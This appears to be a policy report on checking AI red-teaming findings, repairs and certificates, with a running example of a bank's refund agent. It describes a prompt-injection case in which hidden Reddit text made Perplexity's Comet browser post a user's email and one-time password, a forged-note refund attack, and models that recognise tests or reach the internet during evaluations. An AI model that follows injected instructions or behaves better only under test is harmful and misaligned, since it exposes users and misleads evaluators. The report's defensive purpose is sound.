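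Despite this fault, the records can still support a claim that the models took control of the network from a foothold inside it, but not that they would have got in from outside. A verifier who finds such a fault in the bank's exercise should similarly ask what the evidence still proves and have the bank narrow its claim.

Zorz lists other differences from a normal company network. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and no security team was responding to the attacks. Both probably made the test easier. The network was also smaller than most, which gave the models fewer possible ways in but less to search through. The combined effect of these differences is hard to judge, so a report should describe them instead of giving a single realism score.

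Excluding unfinished runs can also bias a result. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, and an infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short a twelfth. Excluding that run is reasonable, but a red team could raise its success rate by classifying unsuccessful runs as technical failures. The verifier should check the logs for the reason each run ended, and the programme should specify in advance which reasons justify exclusion.

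Some faults let a test reach systems outside its intended limits. OpenAI has disclosed that its models accessed the public internet during outside organisations' cyber evaluations. Unexpected internet access can endanger other people's systems, and it might also let a model look up a solution that the testers meant it to work out. If testers report that a test was isolated, the verifier should ask for the network logs.

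Other faults can make the agent look safer than it is. The bank's fraud filter might block the testers' network address on the first morning, so that every later message gets the same error. An automated judge would then record thousands of failed attacks, although none had reached the agent. The red team can detect this by requesting an ordinary refund every hour to check that the agent still works. It could also plant a flaw, exploit it, and check that the judge reports a successful attack.

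### Models that recognise a test

In system cards, which describe new models' abilities and safety tests, AI developers have reported signs that some models recognise when they are being tested. If the refund agent's model behaves better during a test, an exercise that finds no problems is weaker evidence of how the agent will treat real customers.

The bank's testers could easily reveal to the agent that it is being tested. They might use an account called "Test Customer 1" with no purchase history, then ask for five refunds of exactly £10. More realistic names, amounts and histories would reduce this risk. The verifier could have some attacks repeated in both artificial and realistic versions and compare the results. If the agent refuses a forged note from Test Customer 1 but accepts it from an account with two years of ordinary purchases, it may have recognised the first attempt as a test,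 or the purchase history may have made the second more convincing.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a verifier with access to it can search for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are useful evidence that the model recognised the test, but their absence proves little, since a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it.

A failure recorded in a test still happened, even if the model recognized that it was being tested. If the ledger shows a second payment, for example, the agent made it. But the failure could be more or less frequent in the test than in real use, because a model that treats the money as fake might pay out more readily.

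### Records, reruns and clean reports

A verifier can check much of a reported failure from records. The chat log and ledger show whether the double refund happened. People can judge again whether each stored response meets the definition of harm, without repeating the attack on the agent. If the logs include every attempt, the verifier can also recalculate the success rate and see whether the red team stopped as soon as it got a good result.

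Ordinary logs often lack the detail needed to check whether findings are valid and repeatable. Chouldechova and colleagues write that many problems with success rates can't be corrected afterwards unless the researchers kept very detailed data, and they ran their own experiments partly because existing logs weren't enough. The bank's programme should therefore require the red team to record unsuccessful attempts as well as successful ones, along with the settings for each attempt, the judge's version and verdict, and the reason each run ended.

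The red team's logs may record that an attack worked in four of five attempts, but only new attempts can independently confirm how often it works. Reruns are also the best way to find out whether a suspected set-up fault affected the result, because the verifier can correct the fault, repeat the attack and see what changes. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, the verifier may be able to confirm that a failure happened but not that it would happen again.

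No transcript can prove that the agent would never pay twice, so a clean report is harder to verify than a report of a double payment, which one sound transcript can prove. Rerunning the same attacks helps little, because if the team was weak, the judge missed a successful attack, or the fraud filter blocked the messages, the same problem could produce another clean result.

The verifier can still confirm a narrower claim, for example that four named testers made 300 attempts of listed kinds against version 4.2, that ordinary refunds worked throughout, and that people who read all 300 transcripts found no successful attack. An insurer would have to decide how reassuring that is.

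## Whether recommendations can be judged

Once the red team has proved that the refund agent paid a customer twice, the bank still needs a fix to prevent it from happening again. The red team's report recommends a fix for each finding. A scheme could assess these recommendations as well as the findings, but it isn't obvious that it should.

The main reason to assess a red team's advice is that an exercise has little value if it changes nothing. The security firm SRLabs, writing about software bugs that AI models find, argues that a count of vulnerabilities is not an outcome. For open-source software, risk falls only after the maintainers accept a report, merge and release a fix, and users install the new version. By that standard, even a fully verified report on the refund agent does not reduce risk until the bank's engineers act on it.

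But a red team can't make its client act. The bank might ignore excellent advice because it plans to replace the agent in the spring, or follow poor advice because it is cheap to carry out. Sinha and colleagues borrow a division of duties from cybersecurity in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. The red team has to demonstrate each flaw and argue fairly for how serious it is. The host, which is the organisation that owns the system, has to develop a repair with the team's help and put it in place. Under this division, a red team may have done its whole job even if its client fixes nothing. The host should also say before the exercise starts what it will need for repairs, such as a written report or a live demonstration.

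Counting how many recommendations a client adopts would be a poor test of the red team. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of experiments in which OpenAI fine-tuned its model gpt-oss-120b to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. METR did not attack the model itself, but it published what became of its 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The total doesn't show that OpenAI had implemented five of the six recommendations METR considered highly urgent and only three of the other 11. The sixth urgent recommendation was to set clear criteria for rating a model's dangerous capabilities as "High". OpenAI replied that it weighs several kinds of evidence together, and METR classed the request as partially addressed.

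OpenAI also gave its reasons for rejecting recommendations. Under a certification scheme, the bank could similarly record whether it accepted, postponed or rejected each recommendation, and why. The red team would pass or fail separately, based on the quality of its advice at the time it delivered the report.

### What makes a recommendation good

An assessor can check six qualities of a recommendation without predicting what the client will do. The table compares two imaginary recommendations for the double refund on these qualities. The good one is "Have the payment software block a second refund for the same purchase and pass the request to a member of staff." The poor one is "Make the agent more resistant to manipulation."

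| Quality | Good recommendation | Poor recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable to a finding | Cites the double refund, its transcript and the ledger entry | Cites nothing |
| Ranked by severity | First, because the attack takes money and usually works | "High", like all the team's other advice |
| Specific | Names the rule and the software that will enforce it | Doesn't say what to change |
| Feasible | The bank's engineers estimate six days' work | Nobody can estimate the work |
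| Assigned to an owner | The payments team, by 6 November | "The bank" |
| Checkable by retest | A second refund must fail however the customer asks for it | No test result would clearly count as failure |

The red team can't supply all of this alone, because it rarely knows who maintains the bank's payment software. The European Union's 2025 rules for red-team exercises at financial institutions divide this information among several documents. The testers' report describes the findings, the causes of successful attacks and the recommended repairs, with priorities. The institution's defenders then write their own assessment of the findings and recommendations. Finally, the institution submits a plan that lists the cause of each shortcoming, the repair, its expected completion, the staff responsible and the risk of not carrying it out. Where relevant, the plan also covers risks that the repair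 itself would create.

Software can help trace findings back to the attacks that produced them. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) turns attacks into findings that contain the prompt, the response, a severity rating and a link to the full conversation. It bases severity on how far the model complied and what category of harm the attacker sought, not on the actual loss. A bank, for example, would also want to know how much money left the account.

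Severity also depends on who might exploit the flaw. An expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to act on a weakness that takes more than 20 exchanges to expose, because ordinary users don't behave that way. That may be reasonable when the risk is that a chatbot upsets someone by accident, but not when a thief could use the weakness to get a second refund, because a thief would be willing to spend an hour on it.

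A recommendation can have all six qualities and still be bad. "Block any message that contains the words 'approved by'" is specific, cheap and easy to test, but a thief can get around it by writing "authorised by". The Bank of England found from 13 exercises at financial firms in 2025 that quick repairs often left underlying weaknesses in place, which led to recurring vulnerabilities. A scheme should therefore also require the team to name the cause of a failure, as far as it is known, and explain how the repair addresses that cause.

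The cause of a weakness in an AI model may be unknown or impossible to fix. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating such a weakness as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability within that class. For the refund agent, the class might be "believes documents that customers supply", and the forged approval note would be one vulnerability in it. Blocking that note leaves the others open. They recommend designs that put several layers of protection around the model and don't rely on it being perfectly secure. The limit in the payment software fits this advice because it holds even when a customer has fooled the agent.

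Whether a repair is worth its cost depends on figures that the red team often lacks. Suppose the bank expects 50 double refunds a year at £80 each, and the limit would stop 90% of them, saving £3,600. If staff had to handle 600 honest requests for a second refund at £5 each, that would cost £3,000, leaving the bank £600 a year better off before paying for the engineers' time. With only 30 double refunds a year, it would lose £840. The advice is the same in both cases, so an assessor should give it the same verdict. The assessor can check that the red team stated its assumptions in the report and that the bank's records make them plausible. One assumption is that thieves won't share the trick online. If they do, the estimate of 50 could be far too low.

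### Retesting the repair

The obvious way to retest a repair is to repeat the original attack, and Japan AISI advises red teams to keep records partly for this purpose. The repair has failed if the attack still works, but if the attack no longer works, the bank knows only that the repair stops that attack, and perhaps only that wording of it.

In 2025, retests twice found that Perplexity had not fully fixed a flaw in Comet, its AI web browser. When a user asked Comet to summarise a web page, it could follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in the page. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, demonstrated this with a Reddit comment that made Comet find the user's email address and a one-time password, then post both as a reply. They reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. On 13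 August the flaw appeared to be gone, and a week later they published the details. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack.

In October the researchers' employer, Brave, found another way to attack Comet, which according to PPC Land used the browser's ability to answer questions about screenshots. Brave makes a competing browser, so it had a commercial reason to keep looking. The history still shows that one clean retest proves little about a whole class of attacks.

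A better retest uses variants that the engineers haven't seen. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic way to write them. Its attack model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a prompt, and favours the combinations that work. For the refund agent, the goal would stay the same, but the customer could be a grieving widow, a shop manager or a bank employee, and the forged note could be a photograph or a quoted email. Some variants should attack the repair itself, for example by asking the agent to record the second refund as a goodwill payment.

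The number of distinct variants matters more than the number of repeats, because sending the original note 30 times doesn't test the others. If 30 different variants all fail, and they are a fair sample of those a thief might try, the bank can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of such variants would work. Getting that figure below 5% takes 59 variants, all of which must fail. No one can guarantee a fair sample of everything a thief might think of, so these figures are best read as optimistic.

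Liang and colleagues used ARES to repair a small language model and the reward model that scored its answers during training. They report that the language model became substantially safer on several adversarial benchmarks, while its rate of needless refusals held steady. They had included training data meant to prevent over-correction, and they measured needless refusals with a separate test. A retest that counts only successful attacks would miss such refusals and would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every refund.

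The bank should therefore send the same set of honest requests to the agent before and after the repair. If the agent wrongly refused 2 out of 200 before and 14 afterwards, the repair has made it refuse more honest requests, which the attack results don't show. The set should include awkward but legitimate cases. For example, a customer who returns a coat in May and the matching hat in June needs two refunds for one purchase, and wouldn't get the second if the payment software blocked it without passing it to staff. *RvB* (2026) likewise describes an automated procedure that checks that a patch to a program's code removes the flaw and doesn't break anything else. If the flaw persists, the procedure sends the patch back for more work.

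The bank should also give the testers the same instructions in both rounds so that the results can be compared. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* found that instructions alone can change how many attacks succeed. The bank can add new instructions in another part of the retest and report those results separately.

### How often clients fix flaws

The best published figures on repairs come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year* (2026) reports that clients had fixed 38% of high-risk flaws in AI and language-model applications, the lowest share for any type of application it tests. The Cyentia Institute analysed the data, which came from Cobalt's tests of more than 2,700 organisations. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* puts the share for APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate,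 at 77.3%. A year earlier, Cobalt had reported that 21% of serious language-model flaws were fixed.

Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves. He told SC Media in 2025 that clients depend entirely on the model's provider for a new version. This is another reason not to fail a red team for flaws that its client left open. It is also a reason to prefer advice that the client can carry out alone, such as limiting which data and tools the model can reach.

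The median time clients took to fix high-risk AI flaws also rose, from 19 days to 36, which Cobalt interprets as a good sign. That is plausible if clients used to fix only the easy flaws and have now started on harder ones, because the median covers only fixed flaws.

A verifier shouldn't rely on executives to say whether repairs happen on time. In Cobalt's survey, 57% of executives thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for repairs, but 15% of the security staff who do the work agreed.

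These figures count repairs, and don't show how many would survive a retest with new variants. Evidence on whether fixes last seems to consist mostly of individual cases like Comet. Ofcom cites another, from the media-monitoring company NewsGuard. In 2023 OpenAI and Google reportedly strengthened their chatbots' safeguards, but five months later the chatbots were producing false narratives as readily as before. In its 2024 discussion paper, Ofcom was still asking for examples of red teaming that had led to new safeguards shown to make a model safer.

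The same paper lists ten good practices, which are not formal guidance. Five of them bear on what happens after an attack succeeds:

- Set measures of success and thresholds for calling a model unsafe.
- Repeat the red teaming after major changes, including before and after adding safeguards.
- Document the methods and share the results as widely as possible.
- Reserve time and resources for repairs.
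- Keep open the option of cancelling the release or limiting it to a few trusted users.

The fourth is easy to neglect in a budget. Ofcom estimates that a hypothetical exercise on a children's chatbot would take 143 person-days, but it leaves out the cost of any safeguards because that cost depends on what the team finds. A scheme could require the bank to set aside money for repairs before the attacks begin, and to state which result would delay the launch. Both requirements are easy to check and don't depend on the red team.

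### When the adviser checks its own advice

Suppose the firm that recommended the limit on refunds also carries out the retest. If it finds a way around the limit, it has to tell the bank that the firm's own advice was inadequate, so it may prefer to repeat the forged note ten times and report success. A firm that sells repairs also has an opposite incentive, because it can profit from finding that the first repair wasn't enough.

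Banning red teams from giving advice would remove the conflict but waste what they know. The person who fooled the agent is well placed to guess how a thief would get around a new safeguard. The EU's rules for financial institutions instead require testers to recommend repairs. The rules also limit testers' ties to companies that are defending the institution at the same time, although an institution may make exceptions if it takes measures against the risks and records them.

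The bank can separate the roles in a similar way. The red team proposes repairs, and the bank's engineers choose, build and own them. The red team can replay its own attack, which it knows best. Someone who neither proposed nor built the repair then writes new variants of the attack, runs them and decides whether the repair passed. The independent verifier could do this, as long as it hasn't given advice on the repair. It may point out that a recommendation omits the effect on honest customers, but if it suggests a better limit, it shouldn't judge whether that limit works.

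Bringing in another tester costs money because that person has to learn how the agent works. For a minor flaw, the bank might accept a retest by colleagues of the original team who had no part in the advice, if the statement discloses this. For a flaw that lets customers take money, an outside retest is probably worth paying for. In *DORA*, Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, lists proof that institutions have overcome their vulnerabilities among the documents it expects from resilience testing. It accepts certificates from third parties only if those parties are independent and suitably qualified.

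## Whether a certificate deserves confidence

Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, can demand to know whether the body that issued a certificate was independent and qualified, but most people who see a certificate for a red-teaming exercise have only the certificate and what they know about the scheme.

### When a certificate is informative

Suppose that half of all red-teaming exercises are good and half are weak. If every exercise had a certificate, having one would tell a reader nothing. A certificate helps only if weak exercises are less likely to have one, either because they fail the assessment or because the people who ran them don't think it worth paying to apply. Bayes' rule combines the two effects:

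odds that a certified exercise is good = (good exercises / weak exercises) × (share of good exercises that apply × share of those that pass) / (share of weak exercises that apply × share of those that pass)

If 60% of good exercises and 60% of weak ones apply for a certificate, and the assessor passes 90% of the good applicants and 75% of the weak ones, the odds that a certified exercise is good are 1.2 to 1. The certificate raises the probability that the exercise is good from 50% to 55%, which is hardly worth paying for. If the assessor passes only 15% of the weak applicants, the odds are 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

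The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that employers can learn something from a degree even if the course teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get one. A certificate for red teaming could work in a similar way. Suppose applying costs £20,000 and a certificate brings in £50,000 of extra business. A good team with a 90% chance of passing expects £45,000 of extra business, so it applies. A weak team with a 30% chance expects only £15,000, so it does not apply. If a more lenient assessor gave the weak team a 50% chance, it would expect £25,000 and apply too.

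Raising the fee to £30,000 would deter the weak team again, but it would also exclude good teams that have less to gain. The clinicians who test whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders might get only £15,000 of extra work from a certificate, so even the original fee is too high for them. Making the assessment hard for weak exercises to pass works better than charging every team more.

Free resubmissions can undo this. If the weak team may submit three exercises for one fee, its chance of passing at least once rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. It would then expect to gain £33,000, so it would apply. A bank could similarly hire three verifiers and show outsiders only the most favourable statement. A public register that lists each verification when it starts would make this harder to hide.

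In verification under ISO/IEC 17029, a client can correct its claim before the verifier decides, as the bank did when it changed its number of findings from 20 to 19. If most clients do the same, nearly all will end up with a confirmed claim, and readers will learn little about the quality of the exercise from the existence of a statement. They will have to look at the details, such as the 40 person-days of work and the exclusion of the payment processor.

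### What different readers can infer

Suppose a smaller bank wants to buy the refund agent. It can infer from the November statement that the claims about version 4.2 passed an independent check. It then needs to find out whether it is buying version 4.2 and will give the agent the same tools. If a competing supplier has a statement from another programme, the bank can't simply compare the number of findings, because one programme may count duplicates that the other merges.

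How much a missing certificate should lower a buyer's confidence depends on how common certificates are. If 80% of good exercises and 10% of weak ones have a certificate, an exercise without one has only an 18% chance of being good, assuming again that half of all exercises are good. In a new scheme, the shares might be 4% and 0.5%. An uncertified exercise would then have a 49% chance of being good, almost the same as the 50% for all exercises. CREST accredited its first four AI testing firms only in November 2026, so the lack of this accreditation is not yet a reason to doubt a firm.

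An insurer can learn more than a single buyer because it sees claims from many policies. If claims average £9,000 a year for certified agents and £12,000 for uncertified ones, it can charge less to insure the certified ones without knowing why. The certified exercises may have led to better repairs, or careful companies may be more likely to seek certificates. But the bank could make its agent riskier after getting the discount, for example by doubling the agent's refund limit, so the policy should require notice of important changes.

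Before making certificates compulsory, a regulator needs to know whether they reduce losses or whether careful companies are just more likely to apply. If careful companies are just more likely to apply, forcing careless ones to get a certificate might not reduce their losses much. Compulsory certification would also remove whatever outsiders could learn from a company's decision to apply. A regulator can use voluntary certificates more safely by inspecting uncertified companies first, or by demanding the full report behind a certificate when something looks wrong.

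A member of the public who sees a badge beside the chat window can infer that somebody once paid for an assessment and passed it, but not which version the assessor examined or what the assessor left out. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation states that its accreditation of testers doesn't guarantee a safe system, but few of the bank's customers would look for that disclaimer.

The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU) studied certification in fields such as aviation, healthcare and sustainability. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), it says that credible schemes explain their goals, definitions and methods in appropriate detail, and communicate openly what their results mean. It also notes that patients often rely on medical professionals to judge a product for them. Consumer groups could do this for AI certificates, reading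 the full statements and telling bank customers which ones matter. They would need access to those statements, not just a badge.

### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

These inferences also depend on the assessor reporting what it finds. An assessor may be reluctant to do so if the organisation it assesses chooses it, pays it and can replace it next year. The best evidence on this problem comes from industrial pollution.

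In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system, while the others hired auditors as before.

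The new system changed several things at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. So for every 100 plants, at least 52 of the 93 reports of compliance were wrong. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the largest reductions came from the worst polluters.

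The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can affect their honesty, because plants were assigned to the new system at random. But it tested the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might get a much smaller benefit.

Repeat measurements should also work fairly well for checking red-teaming findings. A scheme owner could have someone else repeat a random sample of the bank verifier's reruns on the frozen copy of version 4.2. With enough reports, it could also look for suspicious patterns like the one in Gujarat. For example, if a verifier recorded far more findings recurring in exactly four of five attempts than in either three or five, the scheme owner should ask whether the verifier had inflated some results to meet the threshold.

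Repeat measurements are less useful for checking a red-teaming report that lists no flaws than for checking a pollution audit. An engineer with the right instrument can measure the soot that an auditor ignored, but a second red team may miss the same flaw as the first. Gujarat's auditors mostly seem to have lacked a reason to be honest. Red teams and their verifiers may also lack skill, which changing how they are paid wouldn't fix, at least in the short run.

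Random assignment would be harder too, because it needs a pool of assessors who can do the same job, and few people can judge an attack on an AI agent. A random draw might assign the bank an assessor whose expertise is in chatbots for children. A scheme could instead draw from a short list of verifiers who know about payments and have no ties to the bank or its red team. The bank could then no longer choose a lenient verifier, but with only three names on the list, it might soon get to know all of them.

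The effect on pollution is probably the result that carries over least to AI red teaming. Gujarat's regulator could punish plants that broke the limit, so an honest report exposed them to penalties. Under a voluntary AI scheme, a bank that received an embarrassing report could keep it private and leave the flaw unfixed. Honest verification could put similar pressure on the bank only if its supervisor, insurer or payment processor saw the report.

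### Online trust seals

A certificate can also mislead when its issuer is honest but undemanding. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices for a fee. *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results* (Edelman, 2011) compared certified and uncertified sites among more than 500,000 that customers of an American internet provider had visited. It measured trustworthiness using SiteAdvisor, a service that ran automated tests for problems such as spam and unwanted software.

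In SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's privacy seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites on the list. Most certified sites were fine, but a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, which means that a scheme attracts the wrong applicants. A dubious site has much more to gain from a seal than a well-known retailer, because shoppers already trust the retailer. If the requirements are easy to meet, the dubious site applies and passes. In the formula above, weak applicants would then be more likely than good ones to apply and about as likely to pass, since a certifier that depends on fees has little reason to turn customers away.

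The Better Business Bureau's privacy seal didn't have this problem. Sites with it were slightly more likely than others to be trustworthy, which Edelman linked to stricter checks on applicants. This suggests that the value of an AI certificate depends on the scheme's requirements.

Edelman did not assign seals at random, so the study can't show that certification made any site behave worse. TRUSTe mainly assessed whether a site had an acceptable privacy policy and followed it, while SiteAdvisor tested for other kinds of misconduct. A site could honestly disclose that it would send users a lot of spam. Similarly, an AI agent could earn a security certificate and still give terrible advice.

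Of the possible AI certificates, a badge for bank customers is most like a trust seal, and a detailed statement for an insurer's technical staff is least like one. Selection could still affect the statement, because the developers most eager to buy certificates for their red teaming may be unknown startups or companies that have just had an embarrassing incident. A scheme owner could check for this by comparing the later incident records of certified and uncertified companies of similar size, as Edelman did for websites.

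### The White House accord

The largest AI developers have now promised to hire outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, it calls for four layers of control over frontier models:

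1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

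The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text leaves open whether these steps should later become law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the mechanism for addressing AI's risks was still under discussion.

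The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and the White House published them. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each of the six companies has committed to do:

| Due by | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
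| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public its plan and timetable for technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

These commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The deadlines also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has written its own standards for the controls. An auditor who joins that early could point out weaknesses in a draft, but one who helps to write the standards would later be reviewing its own work. Verifiers under ISO/IEC 17029 have to manage this threat to impartiality, among others.

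The accord describes the auditor as independent and external, but it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how the parties should handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a "critical gap", and the article's headline calls it a "giant loophole". One developer could keep its promise with a thorough investigation, and another could do so with a friendly consultant who examines very little. The article discloses that Desai heads Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Schellman could therefore profit from stricter rules on who may do this work. The criticism doesn't depend on Desai's motives, because anyone can check it against the accord, whose two pages are mostly short commitments and signatures.

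Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, manage conflicts in writing, use defined criteria and have their own work reviewed. The article also warns against assuming that technical evaluators, who understand models and attacks, or assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence, are qualified for everything. If the six companies used a well-known accounting firm, it might be very good at checking that a monitoring team meets every week but have nobody who could get a model past the monitor.

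As it stands, outsiders will learn little from knowing that one of the six companies has an auditor. All six have promised to have one, so having one won't distinguish a careful company from a careless one. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's board. A customer or insurer would need to know at least the auditor's name, the scope of its work and what the company refused to show it.

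### Who counts as an independent evaluator

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than the accord. Developers that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the developer, and free from its control when they reach their conclusions.

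A small evaluator that earned 80% of its income from one developer would presumably fail that test, but it is less clear whether one that earned 15% would. The code also allows exceptions, including when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or when the developer has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while few qualified evaluators exist, though it would be worth checking how hard the developer looked.

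The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. But the EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and following the code is one way to show compliance. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. A signatory that used a plainly unqualified evaluator would therefore risk more than a company that did the same under the accord.

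The most detailed rules are in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 from U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The draft would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" and undergo an audit every six months. It defines them as developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These rules would not cover the bank's refund agent, but they might cover the model behind it.

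A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would issue the licences. Applicants would submit a plan setting out their benchmarks and methods, how they will keep up with new technology, and how they will verify that a developer has corrected its failings. The Center would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Applicants would also have to show that they are independent of the AI industry as a whole, not just of the developer they audit. They would report their sources of funding and audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts of interest.

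This requirement is stricter than the EU code's, and it could be difficult to apply because a verifier hired and paid by the developer earns income from the AI industry. The U.S. House of Representatives draft leaves such questions for the Center to resolve in regulations. A broad reading could exclude firms that sell red teaming to developers, which employ many of the people best able to judge it, while a narrow reading could let a firm bid for consulting work from a company it has just audited.

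Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the draft leaves the most important choice to developers, who pick their own verifiers from those with licences. But the Center could order extra audits to reproduce earlier findings, as engineers repeated measurements in Gujarat. It would also have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out not to control catastrophic risks acceptably. That would give verifiers a good reason not to favour their clients, as long as such failures were likely to be discovered.

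Lawsuits would add little pressure on licensed verifiers, because the draft makes them immune from claims over catastrophic harm from models they audited, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Immunity could help attract verifiers to a job where one mistake might bankrupt them. It would also make the threat of losing a licence more important. The draft has no bill number and isn't law, so it places no duties on anyone. Even if Congress passed it unchanged, the audit section would lapse after three years unless renewed. Since the first audit wouldn't be due until the end of the first year, a developer might undergo only four or five audits in that time.

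AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. A highly skilled evaluator could fall short of it on a job where the developer controlled what the evaluator published, and meet it on the next. The standard is voluntary and already in use, since Transluce has agreed to document its pilot at OpenAI against it. But AEF-1 comes from evaluators themselves, and meeting its conditions doesn't prove that an evaluator is skilled.

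| Text | Skill | Independence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Undefined | "Independent", undefined | Voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December |
| EU code of practice | Expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | No dependence on the developer or control by it | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with binding law |
| U.S. House of Representatives draft | An approved plan and qualifications set by the Center | Independence from the AI industry | Discussion draft, not in force |
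| AEF-1 | Not its main subject | Minimum conditions for each evaluation | Voluntary and in use |

One of the accord's signatories could combine these approaches without waiting for a law. It could choose an auditor that meets the EU code's test of skill, provide the working conditions in AEF-1, and publish the auditor's other income from AI companies. Customers could then see which of the six companies had taken the promise seriously.

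### When a statement expires

Even a sound statement from a well-qualified verifier becomes less useful with time. The bank may switch to another model or give the agent a new tool, or thieves may learn a new way to attack it while the agent stays the same. The November statement would still be true of version 4.2, but it would be less useful for predicting what happens next.

Certifiers usually deal with this by setting a fixed term, such as the 12 months for which Singapore accredits testing firms. Everyone knows when the term ends, and the holder can plan for renewal. But a year is arbitrary for a system that changes every week. Suppose each weekly update to the refund agent has an independent 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. The chance of at least one such flaw after n weeks is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or 23% after 13 weeks and 65% after a year. If the insurer can tolerate a 10% chance, it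 should stop relying on the statement after five weeks.

A fixed term also works only if the certifier enforces it. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe, which told the public that it rechecked sites every year, had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000. Visitors saw the same seal whether or not TRUSTe had rechecked the site.

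RTAU describes a trade-off from cybersecurity, where certified products also keep changing. A more detailed certificate generally stays relevant for less time. A statement about version 4.2 is precise but out of date once the bank releases version 4.3. A certificate for the bank's procedure for testing each release could last much longer, but an insurer would learn less from it about the release now handling customers' money. RTAU suggests looking at a system as a whole instead of concentrating on individual measurements. That may make a certificate last longer, though a broad judgement is harder for others to check.

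Another option is to end or suspend the statement when something important changes, but it is hard to decide which changes are important. In the U.S. House of Representatives draft, a "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing its weights, that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This definition is partly circular, because a developer has to know whether a change calls for an assessment before it can tell whether the change is substantial. The Commerce Department could set clearer criteria by regulation.

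A company also has a reason to call its changes small, and several small ones can add up. Ten edits to the refund agent's instructions might each look harmless but together make it much more willing to accept a customer's documents. A programme can reduce this problem by listing the triggers in advance. For the bank, the list might look like this:

| Event | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The bank replaces the underlying model | The statement stops applying until the red team tests the new version |
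| The bank adds a tool or raises the refund limit | The statement stops applying to that function until a retest |
| The bank edits the agent's instructions | An automated test repeats the known attacks and some new variants before release |
| Researchers publish an attack that might work on the agent | The bank tests it within seven days and tells the verifier the result |
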